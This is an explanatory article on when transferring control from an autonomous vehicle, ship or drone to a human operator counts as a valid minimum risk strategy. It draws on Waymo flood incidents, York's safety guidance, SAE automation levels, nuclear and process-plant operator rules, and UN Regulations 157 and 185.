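# When handing control to a human operator is a valid minimum risk strategy for an autonomous system

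## What a minimum risk strategy is and where handover fits in

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, drone, ship or robot, can make decisions without direct human control. Its makers can vouch for its safety only under the conditions they planned for, but in open use it may encounter other conditions, or part of it may fail. A minimum risk strategy is their planned response to such an event, meant to keep risk as low as possible. One possible strategy is handover, the transfer of control from the system to a human operator. Engineers and regulators disagree about how far a design may rely on it.

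On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo driverless taxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The flood washed the car into Salado Creek. Navarro and Clayton (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* that nobody was hurt. Waymo then recalled the driving software of 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

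A car in that position has four broad options. It can return to roads and conditions in which its makers have shown it to be safe. It can stop. It can continue with caution, as the San Antonio car did. Or it can hand over to a human, who would have to be remote if the car is empty.

Stopping carries risks of its own. During a storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, a Waymo car stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manhole covers. It blocked one of the few lanes still open and worsened the queue behind it, as Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*. A passenger elsewhere in the city described spending an hour and a half in a Waymo that had pulled over more than ten times. The company suspended its service that day, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026).

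Keeping cars away from floods is the simpler remedy where it works. On the day of the San Antonio accident, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars may operate, using weather-related controls and map changes. These restrictions reduce how often cars encounter deep water, but a car that does encounter it still needs a planned response.

### The operating domain and the York guidance

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses the flash flood as an example of conditions that arise too suddenly for a vehicle to anticipate or avoid. The University of York first issued the guidance in July 2022. Version 1.1 followed in July 2026, with most changes in the chapter on verification. The guidance is for engineers and assessors who have to build or judge a safety case, which is a structured argument,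 backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which its makers can demonstrate that it is acceptably safe while working autonomously. Hawkins and colleagues call this the operational domain model (ODM). The car industry's term, operational design domain (ODD), has a slightly different definition. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for automated road vehicles, defines the ODD as the conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". The ODM definition is stricter, since a maker may design a car for heavy rain without having shown that it is acceptably safe in heavy rain.

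A system can start a minimum risk strategy only once it recognises that it has left its domain, and the boundary is often blurred. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow, on a day when rain turns to sleet and then to snow. They also describe a car that cannot directly measure its rainfall limit, so it uses the fast setting of its automatic windscreen wipers as a proxy. Because sensors lag and readings drift, the guidance recommends leaving a margin by working to a smaller domain than the real one. In San Antonio, the car detected the water but then responded wrongly, so recognition does not seem to have been the main problem.

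Hawkins and colleagues define a minimum risk strategy as how an autonomous system should respond, on moving outside its domain, to minimise safety risk. The right response depends on the system and its surroundings. An underwater vehicle that sinks too deep can return to its domain by rising, but a car cannot change the extreme weather that put it outside its domain. Some strategies are a set of behaviours. For example, a satellite out of contact with the ground may enter a "safe mode", in which it turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the Earth and listens for commands. The satellite has to cope with faults on board as well as unexpected conditions, and so do road vehicles.

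Under the definition, a minimum risk strategy may include handing control to a human operator "where it is possible". Hawkins and colleagues give no test for when it is possible, but they name five challenges that a designer has to deal with: handover time (whether the person can take over safely soon enough), monitoring (whether people can watch a machine for long periods), competency (whether skills survive lack of practice), unsafe override (whether an operator will wrongly interrupt a machine that is behaving safely) and authority (whether it is clear who is in control). A separate web page from the same York group, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.6.2 Defining safe system response to changes*, states that handing back control may be the safest response to some changes and an unsafe response to others, but its entry under "practical guidance" reads "To be determined".

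The guidance also covers failed handovers. If a system recognises the edge of its domain but no operator is available, or if the transfer fails, continuing autonomously can be the safest option left. A designer who chooses handover therefore still has to decide what the system will do when handover fails.

### Fallback, minimal risk condition and the levels of automation

The terminology is most developed for road vehicles. SAE International uses "fallback" for the response to a relevant failure or to an exit from the operating domain. A human performing the fallback may drive on or bring the vehicle to a safe stop, whereas the automated system's own fallback ends in a stop. Handover is appealing largely because a capable person at the wheel can continue the journey.

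The safe stop is the minimal risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the action the vehicle takes to get there without human help. (The UN's 2026 rules for automated driving use "mitigated risk condition" instead, according to an amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs.) The form of the stop depends on the vehicle and the fault. In *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, a car with a minor sensor fault on a fast road may pull onto the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might stop immediately where it is.

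Levels 3 and 4 on SAE International's scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere), differ in who is responsible for reaching that condition. A Level 3 car does all the driving within its domain but may rely on a person as its fallback. When it needs that person, it issues a takeover request (SAE's term is "request to intervene") and keeps driving for at least several seconds afterwards. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition unaided. It may offer a passenger control, but its safety cannot depend on the passenger accepting.

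A Level 3 system relies on a person called the fallback user, whom SAE International expects to be qualified, able to drive and "receptive". A receptive user need not supervise the driving but must respond to a takeover request or an obvious failure such as a burst tyre. Someone can similarly notice a telephone ringing without monitoring it. Level 3 therefore depends on people noticing these events even when they are not watching the road.

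The line between the levels is less firm than it looks, because the standard leaves room for argument about what counts as a minimal risk condition. SAE International allows a stop in the current travel path to qualify. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a critique of this definition built on three cases:

- A driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, and the car physically cannot reach the shoulder.
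- A blizzard closes a narrow road to every vehicle.
- A collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, so that it can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear.

In all three cases, the car stops in a live lane. No driving system could have done better with the broken driveshaft or in the blizzard. After the deer strike, a working system could have reached the shoulder, so the stop reflects a failure of the automation. The proposal is to distinguish the condition a system can attain from the condition it should be expected to attain, given the vehicle and the road but ignoring the system's own limits. The argument is that without this distinction, any car that reliably stops somewhere would count as Level 4, and Level 3 would cease to exist.

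This seems right, and it matters for handover because a designer who claims an automatic backup may mean only that the vehicle will brake to a stop in traffic. The Oak Street car is an awkward case. If other vehicles could still get through the lane it blocked, the car was probably limited by its automation rather than by the road, and stopping there fell short of what one should expect.

### Four states and the moves between them

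To find where a change of control can go wrong, Hawkins and colleagues adapt a simple model from earlier work by John Birch and others. In this model, the system is always in one of four states, depending on whether it is operating autonomously and whether it is inside its domain.

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Operating autonomously | State 1 | State 2 |
| Not operating autonomously | State 3 | State 4 |

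Normal autonomous service is State 1. The San Antonio car entered State 2 when it kept driving into water it could not handle. A person driving the same car through the same storm would be in State 4, where the driver's limits matter instead of the automation's.

Twelve moves between the states are possible, and four of them are handovers from machine to human.

| Move | What happens | York assessment |
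|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Autonomy ends while the system is still inside its domain | Should be safe if the handover succeeds in time |
| 1 to 4 | Autonomy ends as the system leaves its domain | Should be safe if the handover succeeds in time |
| 2 to 3 | The system is already outside, and autonomy ends as it returns | Should be safe; removes high-risk operation |
| 2 to 4 | The system is already outside, and autonomy ends there | Should be safe; removes high-risk operation |

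Of the other eight transitions, four change the location but not the controller. Drifting from State 1 to State 2 raises the risk, and moving back lowers it. Two more are ordinary returns to autonomous operation inside the domain. The last two should never happen, because the machine takes control from a human while outside its domain.

The assessments of the late handovers look too generous. Hawkins and colleagues attach the condition about success and timing only to handovers that start inside the domain, but it surely matters more for handovers from State 2, where the person taking over may already be facing the hazard and will often have less time to understand it. The model also has no separate state for a stopped vehicle, and "not operating autonomously" could describe a vehicle whose alert driver has taken control, as a handover requires, or one that has switched itself off with nobody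 ready to take over.

Handing over too readily is also a fault. The guidance gives the example of an autonomous ship that can steer itself only where the channel is wide enough, so it passes control back and forth with its crew as the seaway narrows and widens. The ship may keep control in a channel too narrow for it, or give up control in open water, where it was coping well and the crew may not be able to take over. Choosing a wider route would avoid some of these transfers.

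### Three roles for handover

The word "handover" covers arrangements that ask very different things of the human. The examples in SAE International's standard show three.

Handover can be the whole fallback. For example, a Level 3 car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams may reach a crash scene it cannot handle. It issues a takeover request, and the user steers around the wreckage and drives on, so no minimal risk condition is needed. If the user does not respond, the car may still have a "failure mitigation strategy" that brings it to a controlled stop in its path, and some Level 3 cars can pull onto a clear shoulder if one is available. But Level 3 does not guarantee a minimal risk condition in every case, and the design depends on the human for an acceptable outcome.

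In a second arrangement, the system tries handover first and falls back automatically if that fails. A Level 4 car nearing the limits of the conditions it was designed for may prompt the passenger in the driver's seat to take over. If the seat is empty or the passenger does not respond, the car reaches a minimal risk condition by itself. A successful handover is the better result because the trip continues, but the automatic fallback is tolerable. SAE International adds that a Level 4 car may be designed not to let the user take over, to reduce the risk of a crash.

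Handover can also come later, once the system is already safe. After a failure, a Level 4 delivery vehicle on a closed campus parks at the side of the road, and a remote driver then brings it back to its yard. The satellite in safe mode, listening for commands, follows much the same pattern. The human doesn't need to react quickly, although time still matters if the stopped vehicle is in the way, as it did on Oak Street. This kind of handover would also have suited the empty car in San Antonio. No one was aboard to take the wheel, but if the car had stopped short of the water, a person could have decided what to do next without hurrying.

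These roles lead to three views about when handover is valid. Under the most permissive view, a human can be the fallback if they are qualified, receptive and given enough warning. Under the second, handover can be the first resort only if the system can reach a minimal risk condition by itself when nobody responds. Under the strictest, safety should not depend on handover, so the machine makes itself safe before people take control to recover it or continue its task.

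## The view that a prepared human can be the fallback

On the most permissive view, a qualified person who is receptive to a takeover request can be the whole fallback, and the machine needs no way of making itself safe. The best argument for this is that people can deal with situations no designer foresaw. In one of SAE International's examples, emergency workers at a serious crash direct traffic off the motorway at an exit. A driver sees what they want and does it, even if that means crossing a painted line or ignoring a sign. An automated car can do the same only if its makers prepared it for a similar enough situation.

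Another argument for a human fallback is that a person's senses are separate from the car's sensors. When a radar fails, the automated system has to choose a response with less information about the road, so a person may be better able to choose. SAE International expects a Level 3 car to give up the driving whenever the user asks, even without a takeover request, because the car may have a fault that its automation does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. The user may feel that fault through the seat before any computer detects it.

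Some systems also cannot simply stop. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying until it lands. A large ship needs a long distance to stop, and in a channel a stopped ship can drift aground or block the way for others. If the automation can no longer cope, the choice is between a human and some second automatic system that can carry on, which may not exist. (A human at the controls is no guarantee, since the crew of Air France 447 lost control of a flyable aircraft in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.)

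The comparison with ordinary driving also supports the permissive view. After a successful handover, a person is driving a car, and other road users already live with that risk. Supporters therefore don't have to show that people are good in emergencies, only that the handover leaves the person about as well placed as someone who had been driving all along. That is still a demanding standard, because a person looking up from a film lacks information that driver would have, such as how fast the van behind is closing.

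### How SAE International defines a human fallback

SAE International's standard J3016 treats driving and fallback as "distinct functions", and a system that can perform one may be unable to perform the other. Fallback can require manoeuvres and judgements that normal driving never does. For example, a car that can follow a queue down a motorway may be unable to cross two lanes to the shoulder after a sensor fails. J3016 therefore allows a Level 3 car to leave the fallback to its user.

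The same reasoning applies to people, though. Someone who drives well from a stop may not be able to take over a car that is already moving towards a problem. SAE International partly addresses this in J3016 by expecting the user to be receptive as well as qualified. But its definition of Level 3 includes only an "expectation" that such a person will respond appropriately, and J3016 contains no evidence that people do.

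A Level 3 system does not have to request that the user take over at every small disturbance. For example, a car that relies on visible lane markings can follow its map and the vehicle ahead through a short faded stretch, and request a takeover only when the markings disappear for longer.

J3016 doesn't specify how much warning is enough, only that the car keeps driving for several seconds after asking the human to take over. In the example of a failed radar, the car slows down but keeps driving for those seconds, although it can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. Even a purely human fallback therefore relies briefly on the faulty machine.

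SAE International acknowledges that J3016 cannot establish whether this is safe. The standard imposes no requirements. A manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on what it intends the feature to do, because no set of tests could conclusively establish the level. A user asleep in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car is still the fallback user, since the term describes a role, whether or not anyone is performing it. SAE International also warns against calling a feature unsafe merely because it relies on a human fallback, and by the same logic, fitting the definition of Level 3 does not by itself make a feature safe.

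SAE International published the current edition of its levels of driving automation in April 2021. Its *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists clearer language on the difference between Levels 3 and 4 among the main changes. The edition also extended Level 3 to vehicles with nobody in the driver's seat, provided that a remote fallback user can be receptive to both takeover requests and evident failures. The definitions may change again, because the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has marked for revision the equivalent text it publishes with SAE International.

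### Nuclear plants and the 30-minute rule

Two older industries have already had to decide when a safety case may rely on a person, and neither treats the presence of a qualified operator as enough. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) is a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator. For faults that develop fast, typically in less than 30 minutes, ONR expects safety systems to start automatically. After that, "no human intervention should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes". This wording comes from ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014). A new edition, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), is out for consultation.

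ONR uses the figure as a design principle, not a measurement of how long operators need, so that engineers install safety systems large enough to work without operators at first. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something has gone wrong, when they may be under stress and facing many alarms they do not yet understand. The risk falls as they have more time to think before deciding.

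ONR turns this into a timeline that a safety case has to satisfy. The clock starts at T1, when the operators learn that the plant needs a safety system. At Tp they have noticed the problem, diagnosed it and planned a response. The case may count on their action only from T2, and they complete it at Tc. T3 is the last moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state. Two rules follow:

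- T2 is the later of Tp and T1 + 30 minutes.
- Tc must come before T3.

If operators were ready 12 minutes after the alarm and then needed 5 minutes to act, they might finish at minute 17. But the safety case cannot assume that they start before minute 30, so the plant has to tolerate 35 minutes without their help. If they needed 40 minutes to get ready, it would have to tolerate 45. In the first case, the 18 minutes between minute 12 and minute 30 are a margin for error in the estimates. ONR adds that time is never the only influence on how well operators perform and may not be the main one.

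ONR quotes slightly different versions of the rule from other nuclear bodies. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) counts the 30 minutes from the initial fault instead of the alarm, and its rule covers only reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggests minimums of 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere on the plant, but expects designers to justify the figure for their own reactor and to assess whether an operator's wrong diagnosis could make matters worse.

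Nuclear safety assessment can credit a person with acting in the first half-hour. The rule against doing so belongs to the conservative analysis of faults that a plant's designers must plan for. For probabilistic estimates, ONR accepts a best estimate of the timing. It also accepts that the rule may be too cautious for simple tasks. For example, a crane driver might get credit for reacting to an alarm in less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already working the crane, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right action is always to stop.

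Existing plants can depart from the rule too, but the company running the plant has to show why it could not reasonably automate the action. It also has to show that people have time, with some margin, to notice the problem, diagnose it, plan a response and act while dealing with their other tasks.

ONR still wants operators to be able to start a safety system before it starts automatically, and to step in during the first 30 minutes if it fails. They should not be able to switch off a system that is responding correctly to a continuing danger signal. This seems a good answer to the argument about unforeseen situations, because it leaves room for human ingenuity without making early safety depend on it. But it works only because automatic systems keep the plant safe for half an hour. The only comparable guarantee in J3016 at Level 3 is the several seconds of continued driving.

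### Process plants and the factor of ten

On a chemical plant or an oil platform, an alarm may prompt an operator to act, such as by closing a valve, before an accident develops. Safety engineers express how much this arrangement reduces risk as a risk reduction factor. If the combination of equipment and operator fails one time in ten, it stops nine in ten potential accidents, and the factor is ten.

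*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) last updated in December 2020, classes an alarm and the operator's response as a low-integrity safety function if they are relied on to reduce risk by a factor of ten or less. Such a function still needs more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary alarm. Above a factor of ten, the alarm and response count as a safety instrumented system and must meet a stricter standard, which allows an operator to be part of the system. EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm*, a definition from a British association of engineering equipment users, says the design must meet at least safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1), the lowest of the standard reliability grades. The probability of failure must be below 0.1 for the whole function, including the operator's action.

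Designers therefore have to prove much more to claim a factor above ten, although many engineers treat ten as a cap. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) described an alarm with its own sensors, a dedicated panel and a controller certified to SIL 3, two grades above the minimum. Many designers were still uncomfortable claiming extra credit for it. Their caution is reasonable, because better electronics do not make the person reading the panel more reliable. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) described some companies that gave alarms no credit and others that allowed a factor of up to 100.

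J3016 includes no such calculation. Under its definitions, a user is the fallback user whether alert or asleep, whereas a process engineer has to include the chance that the operator does nothing. A Level 3 user may also be the last layer of protection, while a plant operator is often one of several.

### The conditions for a valid handover

These rules share six conditions. For process plants, they are clearest in HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* and in Rockwell Automation's *Harnessing Synergy Between Alarm Management and Process Safety in Process Automation*, a supplier's explanation of when an alarm can count as a layer of protection. The nuclear entries in the table come from ONR. The process entries come from HSE, except those on equipment testing and independence, which come from Rockwell Automation because it is more explicit.

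| Condition | Nuclear plants | Process plants |
|---|---|---|
| Clear signal | An unambiguous alarm that stands out enough for operators to notice it in time | An alarm that directs attention to a condition needing timely action |
| Enough time | Time to notice, diagnose, plan and act, with a margin | Alarm settings that leave time to respond before the condition escalates |
| Known procedure | Simple, well-understood actions in written instructions | A defined response to every alarm |
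| Training | Regular practice, with emphasis on decision-making | More training than ordinary alarms require |
| Working controls | Equipment to hand, and feedback that the action has worked | Regularly tested equipment, and a working link to whatever the operator has to move |
| Independence from the failure | Working conditions that still allow the task after the fault | An alarm that the initiating event cannot disable |

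A valid handover needs all six, because a gap in any one can make the others useless. For example, a well-trained operator with plenty of time will still do nothing if the fault has also cut power to the alarm.

The condition about procedures is a problem for the permissive view, which rests largely on people's ability to improvise. Both industries give credit for a rehearsed response to a recognisable alarm, which requires little improvisation. When operators have to diagnose the problem themselves, the nuclear rule allows them half an hour before the safety case relies on their response. A designer can reasonably claim a quick human response to an expected event or a slow one to a surprise, but neither industry's rules give much support to claiming a quick and correct response to a surprise.

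### Control rooms, ships and cars

Control-room operators come closest to meeting all six conditions, which is unsurprising because regulators wrote the rules largely for control rooms. If a reactor's design relies on operators in the first 30 minutes, WENRA expects them to practise the procedure regularly in a full-scope simulator. Operators are in a weaker position on the signal. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* identifies nuisance alarms and alarm floods as problems that affect how dependably operators respond.

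Travelling to the equipment can also use up the time available to act. If the control room has to send someone to a valve, ONR wants the safety case to include the total time for diagnosis, communication, travel and the work itself. The conservative analysis allows at least 30 minutes for diagnosis alone.

Whether a ship's crew can serve as the fallback depends largely on why they have to take over. The autonomous ship described by Hawkins and colleagues needs its crew when the channel becomes too narrow. Charts usually show where that happens, so the system can call the crew well in advance. Steering through a narrow channel is also ordinary work for trained mariners. All six conditions can therefore be met if somebody is on or near the bridge.

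A sudden handover in open water is harder, even though there is more room. The crew may be elsewhere on board and will need time to reach the bridge and find out what is around the ship. A power failure might disable the steering along with the automation, leaving the crew unable to steer. A human fallback is more necessary on a ship because a ship cannot simply stop, but that does not make the fallback more likely to work.

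A driver in a Level 3 car has some advantages over both. A takeover request is a single, specific signal, unlike a flood of control-room alarms. The controls are familiar, and the car must hand them over on demand. The radar fault also doesn't affect the driver's eyesight.

But that independence has limits. Heavy snow can block a driver's view as well as a camera's, and a burst tyre makes a car hard for either a person or a computer to steer. SAE International lists flooded roads, white-out snowstorms and glare ice as conditions that even a human driver may be unable to manage. In San Antonio, a person at the wheel would have had to stop short of the water, as the car should have done.

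Procedure and training are weaker for drivers. SAE International expects makers to explain a system's limits to users, for example in the owner's manual. The user then has to decide alone whether to drive on or stop. A driving licence shows that someone has learned to drive, but not that they have practised taking over from a machine in traffic. J3016 has nothing like the simulator sessions that WENRA expects.

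The widest gap is in time, since thirty minutes is hundreds of times longer than several seconds. The comparison is not entirely fair, because power reactors are complex and their faults can be hard to diagnose, and ONR accepts that the full period may be of limited value at simpler sites. ONR's crane driver is a better model for a car, but the crane driver is already operating the crane when the alarm sounds, whereas a Level 3 user does not have to be watching the road. The right response also varies, since the driver may need to steer around wreckage or pull onto the shoulder. Even physically controlling the car may take too long, as Hawkins and colleagues cite about 35 seconds for a driver to stabilise the steering after taking over.

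The permissive view is most convincing when the handover is predictable and the traffic is slow. A self-driving car in a motorway jam may be able to tell that the queue is clearing and ask the driver to take over while speeds are still low. The driver then only has to resume ordinary driving. The view is much less convincing for a sudden failure at speed, because the user has to work out what is wrong and choose a response within seconds. The crane example suggests that a safety case can rely on people to act that quickly only when the action is as simple as stopping. The designer ought then to explain why the machine cannot do something that simple automatically, as ONR requires for existing nuclear plants.

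## The view that handover needs an automatic backup

Most vehicle regulators now accept handover as a first response, provided the car can reach a minimal risk condition by itself if nobody takes over.

This position relies less on the human than the permissive view does. The car should still stop if the driver has fainted or climbed into the back. If, for illustration, drivers fail to answer one takeover request in ten and the automatic stop fails one time in a hundred, only one request in a thousand would end with a moving car that nobody controls.

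The probabilities that the driver and the backup fail can be multiplied only if the two failures are independent, and often they won't be. Snow on a camera can both trigger the takeover request and prevent the car from finding the shoulder. The backup also helps only when nobody responds. If a startled driver grabs the wheel and swerves, that counts as a response, and the car will normally give up control.

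### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

The most explicit version of this position is in *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), which covers automated lane keeping. These systems keep a car in its lane and control its speed for long periods without driver input. They may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the UN treaty record (United Nations, 2020) lists 57 parties. It initially limited these systems to 60 km/h, which suits traffic jams, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

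The requirements on the car depend on how much warning it gets. A planned event is one known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the car's route. The car must issue the takeover request early enough that, if the driver does nothing, it can complete the automatic stop before reaching the event.

An unplanned event is one that cannot be known in advance, although such events are very likely to happen. The United Nations' examples are roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling from a lorry. The car must issue the request as soon as it detects such an event. It must do the same for any failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation, such as the loss of a sensor.

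The takeover request starts with a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration. The table shows what happens if the driver ignores the request. The distances assume the car holds 130 km/h until it starts braking, then slows at 4 m/s², which is normally the target maximum under the regulation.

| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Issues the takeover request and keeps driving | 0 m |
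| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and adds one the driver can feel | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights | 361 m |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

A car approaching a planned exit at that speed must therefore issue its takeover request at least 524 metres before the exit. If the manufacturer chooses gentler braking, at 2 m/s², the distance grows to 687 metres. At 60 km/h with the firmer braking, about 200 metres is enough. ONR's timeline for nuclear plants works back from a last safe moment in much the same way, but the operator has to finish acting by then. Under Regulation 157, the automatic stop has to be complete by that moment, so a driver who does nothing will interrupt the journey but should not cause a crash.

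Unplanned events can give the car much less than 524 metres of warning. A car doing 130 km/h that detects a fallen load 200 metres ahead will reach it in about five and a half seconds, before the ten-second wait is over. The regulation makes the car responsible for the whole period. While it waits for the driver, it must keep driving, though it may slow down. It should not normally stop, but it must if something is blocking the road, and it has to be able to stop behind a blocked lane from any operating speed. Stopping within 200 metres from 130 km/h would take braking of about 3.3 m/s², which is firm but not extreme.

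If the load falls much closer than that, the car acts without waiting for the driver. The United Nations defines an imminent collision risk as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid. At 130 km/h, that means a stationary obstacle within about 130 metres. The car must then make an emergency manoeuvre, braking fully if necessary or steering around the obstacle. Once the danger has passed, the system continues driving. This seems right, because a driver who has been reading cannot usefully take over in the three or four seconds before a collision.

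Severe failures are the other case in which the ten-second wait does not apply. They include the loss of an essential electronic control unit, and vehicle faults such as brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The wording allows the car to start its minimal risk manoeuvre immediately but does not require it to, and the manufacturer has to declare which failures will make it do so. The failure of a single sensor does not count as severe unless something else makes it worse, so the car could drive without that sensor for ten seconds or more while it waits for the driver.

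Regulation 157 also allows for severe failures after which the system may no longer be able to meet its requirements. Even then, the system must still aim to enable a safe transfer to the driver. The regulation therefore relies on the human for the rarest and worst faults, some of which make the car hard for anyone to control. A maker could add a second control unit or a separate braking circuit, but there will always be some faults that the backups don't cover.

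After the stop, the hazard lights stay on and the car will not move again without manual input. The driver cannot switch the system back on until the engine restarts. A person therefore still has to deal with the stopped car, but no longer has to do so within a few seconds.

The car must wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop, rather than stopping as soon as it detects a problem, probably because a stop on a motorway is itself dangerous and most drivers will take over if given a moment. This ten-second minimum may not be enough for a safe takeover. The regulation separately requires the car to give the driver "sufficient time" to take over safely and to keep checking that the driver is available.

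### The UN rules of June 2026

Regulation 157 covers one kind of feature on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, from Level 3 upwards. The same technical requirements come in two legal forms, because two international agreements with different members govern vehicle rules. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains the difference. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU and Japan. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members also include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country decides whether to adopt.

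The June vote did not bring Regulation 185 into force. According to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force on the same day, unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. That many objections look unlikely, since CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Entry into force would then come at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put it roughly one month after the vote, which does not fit this procedure.

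The GTR has no comparable date. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), which the US regulator published while the GTR was still a draft, explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of a GTR into its national rules. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

The new rules divide automated driving features into two classes. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, ADSF-1 features need a fallback user and ADSF-2 features do not.

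Before an ADSF-1 feature transfers control, it must check that the fallback user is ready. If no fallback user is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, the UN's new term for a minimal risk condition.

This is stricter than SAE International's definition of Level 3, which does not require an automatic fallback. In countries that apply Regulation 185, carmakers seeking approval for a new automated driving system will therefore no longer be able to rely on handover to a human alone, whatever level they claim.

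Handover still has a use under these rules, for example when a police officer is directing traffic. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks these negotiations, draft UN guidance from April 2026 would let an ADSF-1 feature respond to the officer's instructions by transferring control to its fallback user. A car without a fallback user would need another strategy, such as remote intervention or letting the officer drive it.

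### What the 2026 rules leave open

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed explanation that the rules establish when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under this guidance, the vehicle would be expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on. It could stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space, although these outcomes are very different for the people in the car and those behind it.

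Negotiators have also disagreed about whether the two classes of feature should meet the same standard. In April 2026, SAE International objected to draft guidance that set a lower standard for the stop when a fallback user is present. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE proposed requiring features in both classes to aim to stop in a safe location after leaving their operating domain. Four days later, another paper recommended dropping a related explanation because the group had not fully explored how the classes would differ.

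SAE International's proposal is safer than a lower standard for cars with a driver, since the class of a feature is a poor guide to the state of the person in the seat when the car stops. The obvious argument for a lower standard is that a driver can soon move a car that stops in a live lane, whereas an empty car may sit there until help comes. But the automatic stop exists for occasions when the driver has not responded. A distracted driver may well move the car within seconds of the jolt, but one who has had a stroke will not, and the car cannot easily detect the difference.

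Another dispute concerns what a system should do when there is too little time for a handover. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that would require the system to end a handover attempt and go to a mitigated risk condition if time runs out and the user is not suitably engaged. If there was never enough time, the system would have to go to that condition without attempting a handover.

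The second of these changes matters because a system that always requests a handover first can waste its last useful seconds on a person who cannot help. Under the amendment, handover would be a valid first step only when there is time for it. Otherwise, the car would stop first. The proposals also treat user-requested handovers differently. If someone asks for control and then fails to take it, the car could keep driving, which is sensible because nothing is wrong with the car.

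What should happen after the stop is also unsettled. In September 2026, the UK circulated a list of open questions about mitigated risk conditions, including how to define them, how to assess their risk and whether the automated feature should switch itself off afterwards. Under Regulation 157, the system switches off and leaves the car to its driver. If an empty robotaxi did the same, it would stay where it was until somebody arrived or the operator found another way to restart it.

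China is writing its own version of these requirements. Its national standard GB 44721-2026 takes effect in July 2027. At a UN meeting in January 2026, a Chinese representative said the country's corresponding regulation was based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Its overall structure is therefore likely to be similar. The Chinese standard uses the term "minimum risk strategy", but Chinese standards generally use it for the automatic manoeuvre that brings a car to a stop, while the York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues uses it for any planned response that minimises risk, including handover.

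### When stopping is itself dangerous

The main objection to requiring an automatic backup is that the backup may put people in danger. A car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway at night creates a new risk even as it removes another. The usual definitions of a minimal risk condition allow such a stop, even if it is still dangerous. SAE International's definition and the one in FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European vocabulary for automated driving, require only that the stop reduce the risk of a crash.

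Drones raise a similar problem. A small drone that loses its navigation might be programmed to land wherever it is, which is a good plan over an empty field. Landing in a lake would destroy the drone but may well hurt nobody, so the lake could even be the best place available if safety is the only concern. The same descent would be a disaster over a crowded beach or with a passenger on board. Whether a landing is tolerable depends on who is below and who is on board, which the designer cannot know in advance for every flight.

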